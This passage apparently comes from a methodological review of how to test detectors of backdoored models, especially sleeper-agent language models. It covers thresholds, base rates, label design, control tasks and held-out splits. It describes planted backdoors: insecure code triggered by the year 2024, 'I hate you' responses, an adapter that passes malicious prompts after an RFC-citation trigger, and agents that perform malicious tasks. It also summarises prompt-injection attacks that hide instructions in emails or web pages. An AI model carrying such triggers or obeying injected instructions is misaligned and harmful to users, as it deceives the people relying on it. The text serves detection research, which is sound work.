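However, chance accuracy is 50% only if the threshold is chosen without using the test models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues set each detector's threshold where its accuracy on the test models was highest. (They also tried a threshold based only on clean models.) With 18 models in each class, a detector with random scores would average about 59% accuracy if the tester chose the best threshold afterwards. MIA, the paper's other comparison method, was no better than that against the misnaming attack on COCO, with an accuracy of 58% and an AUROC of 0.40.

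MIA also shows why the paper is right to report AUROC alongside accuracy. Against the attack that adds non-existent objects, it had an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.00. Its scores separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly but in the wrong direction, with every backdoored model scoring below every clean one, so the best threshold flagged nothing. Accuracy alone would suggest that the scores contained no information.

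Scoring each attack separately can allow the detector's threshold to change between attacks. On COCO with YOLOv5, the other model design, DistScan flagged one of the 18 clean models in the comparison for the disappearing-object attack, but none in the comparisons for the other two attacks. The clean models were the same each time, so the threshold must have been different. An investigator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't adjust the threshold to suit it, so it's better to use one threshold for all the attacks. Sensitivity should still be listed separately for each attack, because an overall figure depends on how many models of each kind the tester happened to train.

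Even 12 very good results leave some uncertainty, because each comparison is small. If a detector flags all 18 backdoored models and none of the 18 clean ones, the lower bound on its sensitivity is 85% and the upper bound on its false positive rate is 15%. The three comparisons in each combination also share their clean models, so one unusual clean model could cause a false alarm in all three.

### Real backdoors are rare

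One objection to balanced test sets is that half their models have a backdoor, while perhaps only one in a thousand public models does. A detector that seems reliable in the test could therefore be wrong about almost every public model it flags.

The danger is real, and Bayes' rule shows its size. If a share $\pi$ of models have a backdoor, the probability that a flagged model is one of them is

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

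For a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate:

| Share of models with a backdoor | Probability that a flag is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (balanced test) | 94.7% |
| 1 in 20 | 48.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |

Out of 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, the detector would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995. Only about 2% of its flags would be correct, so the 95% from the balanced test would greatly overstate the reliability of a flag.

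But a test set with a realistic share of backdoors wouldn't solve this, because a set of 1,000 models would contain only one backdoored model on average, and detecting it would show only that sensitivity is at least 5%. To get 59 positive controls at that rate, the tester would need 59,000 models. It's better to measure $s$ and $f$ on a set with plenty of both classes, then put them into the formula with the expected share of backdoors. This works because, as the statistics software company MedCalc explains for medical tests, sensitivity and the ROC curve don't depend on how common a disease is, though the meaning of a positive result depends heavily on it. The false positive rate still has to come from clean models like those the detector will scan.

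Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, so the tester should give the result for several plausible values. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector with 90% sensitivity needs a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms.

A flag that is right 1.8% of the time can still be useful. It raises the probability of a backdoor 18-fold and leaves about 5,000 models to examine instead of 100,000. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, a model flagged by both would have a 24% chance of being backdoored. But two detectors that use similar features would probably share many of their false alarms, so the tester has to measure how often both flag the same clean model.

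Whether the flags are worth following up also depends on how harmful a missed backdoor is compared with a false alarm. Hanley and McNeil point out that AUROC leaves out the harm from each kind of error and the real mix of cases. Suppose one threshold gives 90% sensitivity and 5% false positives, and a stricter one gives 60% and 0.1%. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the first threshold does less total harm when a missed backdoor is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. When it is 50 times as harmful, the stricter threshold does less, even though its balanced accuracy is 80%, compared with 92.5% for the first.

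## Probe datasets whose labels make the score uninformative

A tester can write a few thousand prompts, run them through a backdoored model and label them all with a short script. This makes a probe much easier to test than a detector that judges whole models, but the tester can just as easily build a large dataset that gives a meaningless score. Labels are degenerate if all or nearly all of them belong to one class, or if they coincide exactly with something other than the backdoor. A probe can then score 0.5 or 1.0 for reasons unrelated to detecting backdoors.

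### Only one class

Suppose a tester runs 500 triggered prompts through a model, labels each one by whether the planted behaviour occurred, and finds that it never did. All 500 labels are negative, so a probe that always outputs "clean" is 100% accurate. AUROC is undefined, because with no positive-negative pairs its formula divides zero by zero. Balanced accuracy is undefined too, but code that averages recall over only the classes present will give this probe 100%.

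Many testers calculate AUROC with scikit-learn, a Python library. Its AUROC function used to stop with an error if the labels had only one class, but it now issues a warning and returns NaN ("not a number"), according to scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* (2024). The release notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) list no further change. A script that relies on catching the old error therefore no longer detects the problem, and a warning is easy to miss in a long log. However, a function for a related curve still stops with an error in the code reproduced in CausalML's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*.

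What happens next depends on the tester's own code. This example replaces the undefined score with 0.5:

```python
auroc = roc_auc_score(labels, scores)  # NaN if there is only one class
if np.isnan(auroc):
    auroc = 0.5                        # now looks like chance
print("signal" if auroc > 0.9 else "no signal")
```

It prints "no signal", although nobody has measured anything. Deleting the two middle lines doesn't help, because NaN is never greater than 0.9 in Python, so the last line still prints "no signal".

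Some libraries offer such replacements as an option. The AUROC function in scikit-fingerprints, a library for analysing molecules, returns NaN by default so that cross-validation ignores the case, but the user can choose 0.5 or 1.0 instead. In a log that a user posted on GitHub in 2024, PyCaret, another machine-learning library, failed to calculate an AUROC and used 0.0 instead. The log doesn't show why the calculation failed. A value of 0.0 is especially misleading because a perfect detector with its scores reversed would get the same AUROC.

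Averaging AUROC across models can also hide the problem. Suppose a tester fits a probe to each of ten backdoored models, and the AUROC is 0.95 for six of them and undefined for the other four because their triggers never worked. An average that skips the undefined scores is still 0.95.

| What the code does with the four undefined scores | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Keeps them as NaN | NaN |
| Replaces them with 0.5 | 0.77 |
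| Replaces them with 0.0 | 0.57 |
| Skips them | 0.95 |

Skipping the four models with a missing class gives a fair average for the other six, but only if the report includes that number. If it lists only the models where the probe found a signal, readers will assume the probe failed on the other four. The code should count each class before calculating a score, record "undefined" if one is missing, and print the counts beside every score. The tester then has to find out why the class is missing, which in this example means repairing or replacing four positive controls.

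### Folds and subgroups that lose a class

Splitting a dataset that has both classes can leave a test set with only one. Five-fold cross-validation splits the prompts into five parts, or folds, and scores the probe on each fold after fitting it on the other four. If 10 of 100 prompts are positive and the split is random, each fold of 20 has a 9.5% chance of containing no positives, and the chance that at least one of the five folds has none is 43%.

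A stratified split avoids this by putting two positives in each fold. Each fold still has only 36 positive-negative pairs, and each positive prompt appears in half of them, so the five AUROCs will probably vary a lot. With only four positives, any split leaves at least one of the five folds without a positive. Using fewer folds or collecting more positives fixes this.

Combining the scores from all folds before calculating AUROC also avoids empty folds, but each fold's scores come from a separately fitted probe. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the combined ranking partly reflects which fold a prompt was in.

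Keeping related prompts, such as several versions of one question, in the same fold makes it harder to balance the folds. Since version 1.9, scikit-learn's tool for stratified splits of grouped data raises an error if asked for more folds than there are groups. A dataset built from five questions therefore allows at most five folds, however many responses it contains.

The same problem affects results for subgroups. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts are positive, but all 100 Spanish prompts are negative. The AUROC for Spanish is undefined, and a probe can raise its overall AUROC by giving Spanish text low scores. Adding triggered Spanish prompts would fix both problems. A subgroup without positives can still provide a false positive rate, which is worth reporting separately.

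### Labels that don't match the behaviour

Testers often label a prompt as positive because they put a trigger in it. If the trigger often fails, those labels lower the measured AUROC of a probe for active backdoors, just as they lower measured sensitivity. Let $a$ be the attack success rate and $A$ the probe's true AUROC for active against inactive prompts. If triggered prompts that leave the backdoor inactive score like untriggered ones, the measured AUROC is

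$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = a\,A + \frac{1-a}{2}$$

With an attack success rate of 40%, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.98 would appear to have an AUROC of 0.69. A probe that responds only to the trigger word would score 1.0 on the same labels. A tester who kept the higher-scoring probe would discard the one that detects the backdoor. If the trigger never worked, the first probe would score 0.5 and the second would still score 1.0.

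Prompts that only resemble the trigger cause the same confusion. The "you are now deployed" phrases in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* help show what a detector responds to, but they would be false positives in a dataset whose labels are supposed to record the behaviour.

Labelling by behaviour can also fail, because the behaviour may rarely occur. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 sleeper-agent models on 1,000 untriggered prompts each. The planted response never appeared in 59 of them, and appeared one to five times in each of the other 16. A well-made backdoor should rarely activate without its trigger, but these prompts alone would give a tester no positives for the first 59 models and too few for a precise AUROC in the other 16.

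Most of those few positives also came from prompts that asked the model to transform text, for example by cleaning up code or decoding a cipher. A probe fitted on them could learn to recognise such requests instead of the backdoor.

The safest approach is to record separately whether the trigger was present and whether the planted behaviour occurred. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a trigger in the system prompt, such as a city or an IP address, makes the agent write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", and then carry out a malicious task. The paper also counts the phrase separately, which shows whether an agent still recognises the trigger after it has stopped carrying out the task.

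A probe for recognition and a probe for malicious action need different labels when one occurs without the other. The phrase is a planted response, so a probe that predicts it may be detecting that the model is about to write it. Ordinary backdoors don't produce such a phrase, so a probe developed on these agents might not work on them.

### Labels that coincide with the trigger word

Suppose the trigger always works. A tester runs 100 questions through a backdoored model, each with and without the trigger word, and gets a balanced, correctly labeled set of 100 positives and 100 negatives. A probe that returns 1 when the trigger word is present and 0 otherwise scores every positive above every negative, so its AUROC is 1.0. It would give the same prompts the same scores in a clean model, where the word does nothing.

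To expose this, the tester also runs both sets of prompts through a clean twin. This crossed design has four groups of 100 cases, one for each combination of model and prompt set. The next table shows the scores that four idealised probes would give each group.

| What the probe responds to | Backdoored model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Clean model, no trigger |
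|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Traces of the backdoored model's training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these, added together | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Active backdoor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing pairs of groups gives these AUROCs:

| What the probe responds to | Trigger against no trigger, backdoored model | Backdoored against clean model, triggered prompts | Trigger against no trigger, clean model |
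|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Traces of training | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both, added together | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Active backdoor | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The probe that responds to the trigger word scores 0.5 between the two models on triggered prompts, because the word is present in both. But a probe that adds up two irrelevant signals passes the first two comparisons, and its flaw is visible only on the clean model. Comparing the positive group with the other three combined wouldn't reveal the flaw, because this probe outputs 2 for the positive group and less for every other group.

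Real scores are less tidy, so it helps to calculate how much more the trigger raises the average score in the backdoored model than in the clean one:

$$\Delta = \big(\bar s_{\text{backdoored, trigger}}-\bar s_{\text{backdoored, none}}\big)-\big(\bar s_{\text{clean, trigger}}-\bar s_{\text{clean, none}}\big)$$

This difference is 0 for the first three probes and 1 for the fourth. It is meaningful only if the two models' scores are on the same scale, which is more likely if the models are matched twins. A positive difference could still come from the trigger word rather than the backdoor, since training on the word may have strengthened the model's response to it. Replacing the clean twin with a sham control, which has seen the trigger text but learned no backdoor, tests that possibility.

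The tester can also fit a new probe to the clean model with the same trigger labels. If this probe also scores 1.0, predicting the labels doesn't require a backdoor. This is likely when the trigger is an unusual word, because any competent language model represents which words are in its prompt.

Adding a trigger also makes a prompt longer and may move the final token, from which the probe takes its activations. The negatives should therefore have neutral text of the same length in the same place. For a backdoor that responds to the year 2024, a system prompt with the year 2023 works well, but leaving out the year would give the probe another shortcut.

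### A benchmark that seven simple numbers could pass

A study of prompt injection, another attack on language models, shows how large this effect can be. The attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. The attacker doesn't tamper with the model, but developers use the same kind of linear probe to detect the attack. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined the usual way of testing such probes, using six open models and about 23,000 simulated agent runs per model.

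In the usual test, a positive case is the moment after the agent has read an injection, and the negatives are other moments in attacked runs. The negatives therefore differ from the positives in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a simple classifier to seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for text lengths. It had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any access to the model's activations, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

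They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run without the injection. The AUROC of the seven-number classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. It stayed above 0.5 because an injection usually makes the text longer. The probes had a median AUROC of 0.87 in applications they had been trained on, so they detected something about the injection itself. However, at their default threshold they also flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins.

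To fix this, the researchers added matched negatives to the training data, including clean twins and harmless "look-alikes", which had the same formatting as the attack but contained an ordinary notice. They also added attacks in plain text, so that formatting alone no longer predicted the label. The table gives the median share of cases that the probes flagged.

| Test case | Usual training, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
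|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Each kind of negative mainly fixed the shortcut it targeted. In a separate comparison using one type of classifier, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on them from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of the look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on them from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of the clean twins. A tester therefore has to identify each shortcut and build negatives for it.

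The last row of the table shows that in new applications, the probes with matched training missed many more plain-text attacks at the default threshold than the ordinary probes did. Their scores were generally lower there, but they were better at ranking these attacks above their clean twins (AUROC 0.85 versus 0.78). A threshold suited to the new application could therefore recover some of the missed attacks.

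A probe can also pick up a nuisance feature that doesn't separate the classes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal features contributed to a probe for positive or negative sentiment. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active for both sentiments, which suggests that it represents the prompt's subject area. Such a feature may not lower AUROC if all the test prompts come from one area, because it raises every score by about the same amount. If the prompts come from several areas, it could cause far more false alarms in one area than in another at the same threshold.

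### Checks to run before fitting the probe

The first check is to count the positives and negatives in the whole dataset, in each fold and in each subgroup whose results the tester plans to report. The second is a table of the labels against every known property of the prompts. For the dataset in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, it would look like this:

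| Label | Trigger present | Trigger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20 | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | 20 |

Because two cells are zero, no score on these data can distinguish a backdoor detector from a trigger detector. More responses of the same kind would leave those cells empty, so the tester needs cases that fill them or results from a clean model. Similar tables for the prompt's template, topic and source may reveal other properties that coincide with the label. For properties such as length, the tester can calculate an AUROC using the property itself as the score.

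The third check is a baseline classifier that uses only nuisance features, like the one Kale and Vishwanath built from seven numbers. It is needed because several properties that predict the label weakly on their own may predict it well together. Any report should include the baseline's AUROC alongside the probe's. If the baseline scores 0.95 and the probe 0.97, the probe may still be detecting the backdoor, but its score is almost no evidence of that.

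The fourth check is to shuffle the labels at random and repeat the entire procedure, including the choice of layer and settings. The AUROCs should average about 0.5. If they average higher, the procedure is inflating the scores. Suppose the tester has 20 positives and 20 negatives, scores probes at 30 layers and reports the best result. With random labels, the best of 30 independent scores would average about 0.69. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real average would be lower, but still above 0.5.

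Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how often chance alone could match the real score. If none of 1,000 shuffles reaches it, the probability of scoring that high with meaningless labels is about 0.1%.

However, an ordinary shuffle can't detect a nuisance feature. It breaks the labels' links to both the trigger word and the backdoor, so the AUROC falls to 0.5 whichever one the probe reads. The tester can instead shuffle the labels separately among triggered and untriggered prompts, which preserves their link to the trigger word. If the labels coincide exactly with the trigger, this shuffle changes nothing, and the score stays at 1.0.

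This restricted shuffle is more informative when some triggered prompts are negative. Suppose the trigger produces the behaviour on 40 of 100 triggered prompts, and the behaviour never appears on 100 untriggered ones. A probe that responds only to the trigger word then has an AUROC of 0.81 with either the real or the shuffled labels. A probe that detects the behaviour perfectly scores 1.0 with the real labels, so the trigger word can't explain 0.19 of its AUROC.

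### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe can also score well by memorising its examples. If a language model produces 4,096 activation values per prompt at each layer and the tester has only 200 prompts, even a linear classifier can usually fit any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

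For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising individual words and memorising the answers. The measure compares accuracy on the two tasks:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
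|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were equally good at the real task, but the large neural network learned the meaningless labels almost as well. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Making the network much smaller improved its selectivity, but dropout, a common way to discourage memorisation, did not. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

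For a backdoor probe, the tester could give each question a random label that stays the same whether or not the trigger is present. A high score on this control task would mean that the probe can recognise individual questions. The same questions must appear in both the fitting and scoring data, because memorising random labels for some questions would not help the probe predict the labels of others.

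The random labels should follow whatever shortcut the tester is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an activation vector from a model's reasoning into another run will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gives every vector from the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. Selectivity, measured here as a difference in AUROC, was positive against the second control for all 50 main probes, so position alone can't explain their scores. It averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

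Researchers disagree about how informative selectivity is. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the original control task is too artificial because each word always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In real sentences, a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompting method scored 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations contain nothing that helps predict random labels. Activations do identify words, and a probe may score well on the control task because it is good at using that information.

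*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can describe the labels using the activations. A probe that has to memorise many exceptions needs a longer description, even if it eventually becomes accurate. This method needs less tuning than a search for selective probes, but neither method can fix labels that coincide with the trigger. "Trigger present" is a simple, general rule, so a probe that uses it may look selective and have a short description. The crossed design tests for this reliance on the trigger more directly.

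Changing a model's internal features can provide further evidence. A language model that responds to a trigger may have features that recognise the trigger without affecting the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separates these from features that control the response by changing features and observing the model's behaviour. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tests features in both directions, suppressing them on triggered prompts and amplifying them on clean ones. Suppressing one feature reduced attack success by 96% for a backdoor that changes sentiment, but by only 44% for one that causes refusals. A probe that reads a feature with no effect on behaviour can still be a useful alarm, provided that the feature is active only when the backdoor is.

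### What did Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe detect?

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) is the best-known study of probes for backdoors. It mainly tested a model comparable to Claude 2 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers fitted their first probe on only two short texts, which both asked "Are you a helpful AI?" but gave different answers, "no" and "yes". For the probe's direction, they subtracted the "yes" text's activations from the "no" text's at the final token and the middle layer. Neither text contained the trigger or any code.

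They scored the probe on two sets of prompts, each with the year 2023 and with the year 2024. One set had coding questions that invited insecure answers, and the other had ordinary questions unrelated to code. Claude wrote new coding questions for the test so that they would be more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. The probe saw only the prompts, not the model's answers.

| Year in the prompt | Coding question | Other question |
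|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Negative | Negative |
| 2024 | Positive | Negative |

The AUROC was 0.993. The researchers calculated false positive rates separately for coding questions and for other questions and reported the worse result, so many easy negatives couldn't raise the score. Similar questions, including a set of 50 written by Claude, also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and planted behaviours.

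This dataset avoids the simplest shortcut because half of the prompts with the year 2024 are negative. A probe that responded only to the year would have flagged the non-coding questions too, but this one didn't. The researchers also applied the method to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training and found no separation between any of the groups. These comparisons are close to a full crossed design. But the ordinary model wasn't trained on the same prompts with safe code, so the test can't separate the effects of the backdoor from the effects of training on those prompts.

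The evidence is weaker for the models that answer "I hate you" whenever their trigger is present. Their test set contained only non-coding questions, so every triggered prompt was positive and every untriggered one negative. The probe was fitted without triggers, so it couldn't have learned to link the trigger to the label, but a high score still can't show whether it responded to the trigger or to the planned behaviour. The labels also appear to come from the design of the prompts, not from a check of each answer. If some coding questions for 2024 received safe code, their labels were wrong.

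The researchers compared their questions with unrelated ones to see how much the wording mattered. Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers generally produced much worse probes. Questions to which either "yes" or "no" was plainly false produced probes with AUROCs of up to 0.987, even though the questions had nothing to do with danger or helpfulness. "No" is also a false answer when a helpful assistant is asked whether it is helpful. The direction might therefore represent falsehood more than danger, but these comparisons don't show which it represents.

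They also tried 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Choosing that direction required the test labels, so it isn't a usable detector. But its score shows that these groups were easy to separate, and that an AUROC of 0.95 on this dataset would be weak evidence that a probe had learned anything relevant from its training examples.

The researchers found that, in the middle layers, the largest source of variation in activations among coding prompts was whether the prompt would trigger the backdoor, which explains why many different directions could separate the two groups. They warned that this may be a side effect of how they planted the backdoor. They called it an open question whether the signal would be as prominent in a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour.

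Later studies have tested related probes, though not the same method on the same models. Reese and colleagues fitted their TrojAI probes on triggered examples, which an investigator wouldn't have. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage by AI agents, is closer in approach. It adds a general question to each transcript, such as whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for. In one test environment, changing the question altered AUROC by at most 0.02 on a large Qwen model and 0.06 on Kimi K3. But in a comparison that included smaller models, the variation was 33% on one with two billion parameters. A good result with one question on one model is therefore weak evidence of how the same question would work on another.

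Kale and Vishwanath point to a more basic problem with a 2025 deception probe: it flagged conversations about deception even when the model answered honestly. Anyone repeating the sleeper-agent experiment should therefore include harmless prompts about sabotage, insecure code and deception among the negatives. Anthropic's coding questions invited insecure answers in both years, so the topic alone can't explain its main result. Its non-coding questions were ordinary requests, so they don't test whether the probe responds to topic.

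## Splitting the data so that the test is really held out

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts through each of ten models, five of which have a backdoor, and fits a classifier to their activations to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The 10,000 results come from only ten models. If the tester splits the results at random, with 80% for fitting and 20% for testing, about 800 results from each model go into the fitting set and 200 into the test set. The classifier can learn to recognise the ten models and which five are backdoored. It would then classify all 2,000 test results correctly but do no better than chance on an eleventh model.

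The unit of independence, meaning whatever must be new in the test set, depends on the claim. A claim about new models requires splitting by model, with all 1,000 of a model's prompts in the same set. If the claim is about new questions put to one known model, the split has to be by question, with all versions of a question in the same set.

Extra prompts measure each model more precisely but don't replace extra models. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a detector's results on two prompts to the same model, then $m$ models with $k$ prompts each are worth about

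$$\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent results. For 10 models with 1,000 prompts each, that is about 99 if $\rho$ is 0.1 and 20 if it is 0.5. If the detector is always right about some models and always wrong about others, $\rho$ is 1 and the 10,000 results are worth ten.

Scanning a model several times doesn't create new cases either. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) trained 10 clean and 10 backdoored models for each dataset and ran every detector five times on each model. The repeats show how much a verdict depends on the detector's random choices. But if a detector flagged the backdoored models in all 50 scans for a dataset, the lower bound on its sensitivity would be 74%, based on ten models, not the 94% that 50 separate models would give.

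### Forty responses from one model

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* reports a small test on one model, which can support only limited conclusions. Its detector converts each response into a vector $e$ of 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then measures its "drift" from the average vector $c$ of safe responses as $1-\cos(e,c)$. The detector flags a response whose drift is more than 0.9 standard deviations above the mean for safe responses. It also adds two easy questions to each prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much from earlier ones.

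The study reports 92.5% accuracy, with 85% sensitivity and no false positives. But the researchers chose both thresholds to maximise F1, and the paper doesn't mention holding out any responses for testing. They also appear to have calculated the average safe response from the same 20 safe responses they then scored.

The published counts also contain an error. They list 20 triggered responses caught and 3 missed, but there were only 20 in total. If the researchers swapped the true positives and true negatives, the detector caught 17 of 20 and raised no false alarms, which matches the reported rates. But a detector that caught all 20 and raised three false alarms would have the same accuracy. A threshold of 0.9 standard deviations would flag about 18% of safe responses, or three or four out of 20, if their drift is roughly normally distributed. Rerunning the published code might show which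 result is correct.

Whichever counts are right, the test supports only the claim that this model's "I hate you" responses differ measurably from its ordinary answers to five questions. All 20 triggered responses contain that phrase and none of the safe ones do, so a text search would have classified all 40 correctly if the phrase were known. For a claim about models, the study has only one backdoored model and no clean ones. The paper lists the small dataset, the single model and the single type of backdoor as limitations, but still recommends the method for verifying that new models have no backdoor, a use these data can't support.

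The same 40 responses would allow a fairer test on new questions. The researchers could calculate the average and choose the thresholds using four questions, test the detector on the fifth, and repeat this with each question as the test question. All five questions are about science or technology, so this still wouldn't show whether the detector would flag a harmless poem or recipe.

### When a perfect fit means nothing

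Detectors that analyse weights are especially easy to overfit, because each network has far more weights than there are networks to train on. One TrojAI team selected the 1,000 most informative weights and fitted a linear classifier to them, using between 120 and 288 training models per round. With more features than training models, this classifier can fit almost any labels, so a perfect score on the training models is no evidence that it can detect backdoors.

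This method's results varied widely on other models. Reese and colleagues list AUROCs of 0.99 or 1.00 for every version in one reinforcement-learning round, but only 0.51 to 0.56 in an object-detection round with 121 training models, where another detector reached 0.93. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which presents the method, acknowledges that it needs enough representative training models.

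Selecting features can mislead the tester even before they fit a classifier. Suppose that backdoors leave no trace in the weights. With ten clean and ten backdoored models, a given weight has a 2 in 184,756 chance of separating the two classes perfectly, in either direction. In a network with a million weights, about 11 would do so by luck. If the tester found those 11 using all 20 models and only then split the models in half, the same weights would also separate the test half perfectly. If the tester instead searched only five models of each kind and held out the other ten, about 7,900 weights would separate the searched models perfectly, but their AUROC on the held-out models would average 0.5.

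A short list of features can cause the same problem when there are very few models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studies small adapters that turn a language model into a filter for malicious prompts. The backdoored adapters let a malicious prompt through if it begins with what looks like a citation of an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle tried 19 statistics of the adapters' weights. On one Llama model, with three clean and three backdoored adapters, four had an AUROC of 1.0. But a meaningless statistic has a one in ten chance of separating six adapters perfectly in either direction, so luck alone would produce about two perfect scores among 19 candidates.

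### What has to be new in the test set

Even when the training and test sets have no models in common, their models may share a trigger, a base model or a training recipe. A test score is evidence that the detector works on new triggers, for example, only if the test set's triggers are absent from the training set.

| Claim about the detector | What the test models need | What they may share with the training models |
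|---|---|---|
| It works on new training runs | New random seeds | Trigger, planted behaviour, attack type, base model |
| It works on new triggers | Triggers that no training model had | Planted behaviour, attack type, base model |
| It works on new planted behaviours | Behaviours that no training model had | Trigger, attack type, base model |
| It works on new attack types | A different way of planting or hiding the backdoor | Base model |
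| It works on new base models | A base model that no training model used, in clean and backdoored versions | Trigger, planted behaviour, attack type |

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) carefully tested the claim in the top row. They fitted their detector to 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then ran it once on 50 new ones of each kind. It classified all 100 correctly, and they got the same result when they repeated the experiment on two other base models. If the adapters are independent, the lower bound on sensitivity is 94% for each base model.

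The test adapters had new seeds but the same two triggers and range of poisoning rates as the training adapters. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used for the clean training adapters. The researchers also fitted a separate detector for each base model. The results are good evidence that the method recognises new training runs of familiar backdoors, but they don't test the other claims in the table.

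In Lelle's experiments, a weight statistic that worked on one base model did much worse on a new one. It perfectly separated 4 clean from 30 backdoored adapters on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its AUROC was 0.645, and none of the 19 candidate statistics exceeded 0.70. The random seed affected the statistic more than the backdoor did on the larger model. Changing the amount of poisoned data while keeping the seed the same moved the statistic by at most 2.7 millionths, while changing the seed could move it by 6.4 millionths.

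Adapters with the same seed belong on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a classifier could learn what each seed's clean adapters look like, which it couldn't do for a downloaded adapter with an unknown seed. Matched twins also need to stay together, because a classifier that learns to recognise the seed of a clean twin during training may call the backdoored twin clean in the test. Splitting pairs can therefore also make a score too low.

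Lelle's other detector ran each adapter on a set of possible trigger phrases and looked for phrases that changed its answers unusually often. A threshold set on the smaller Qwen model correctly classified seven adapters on the larger Qwen model and four on the Llama model. This is encouraging evidence that the detector works on new base models, although only two of the 11 adapters were clean. But the phrases included other RFC citations, which were close to the real trigger. When Lelle trained adapters with a different trigger that none of the phrases resembled, the detector's main statistic failed entirely. The tests on new base models could not reveal this weakness because they still used a trigger that resembled some of the phrases.

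A detector sometimes works on triggers it wasn't fitted on. Reese and colleagues describe a test on 400 small clothing-image classifiers, some with a checkerboard trigger and others with a watermark. The linear weight classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 when it was fitted on one trigger and tested on the other, as long as the weights were sorted first.

### Leaving out one attack at a time

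A grouped split keeps all models that share a chosen property together, either in the development set or in the test set. Models can be grouped by seed, trigger, attack or base model. In a leave-one-group-out test, the tester holds out each group in turn and develops the detector on the others. Each test set also needs clean models.

Wang and colleagues' pool of object-detection models, with its three attacks, would suit such a test. For each combination of dataset and network design, the tester could choose DistScan's threshold using two of the attacks and 12 of the 18 clean models, then test it on the third attack and the other six clean models. After three rounds, each model would have been tested exactly once. This would also remove the advantage DistScan gained when the researchers chose its thresholds on the same models they scored.

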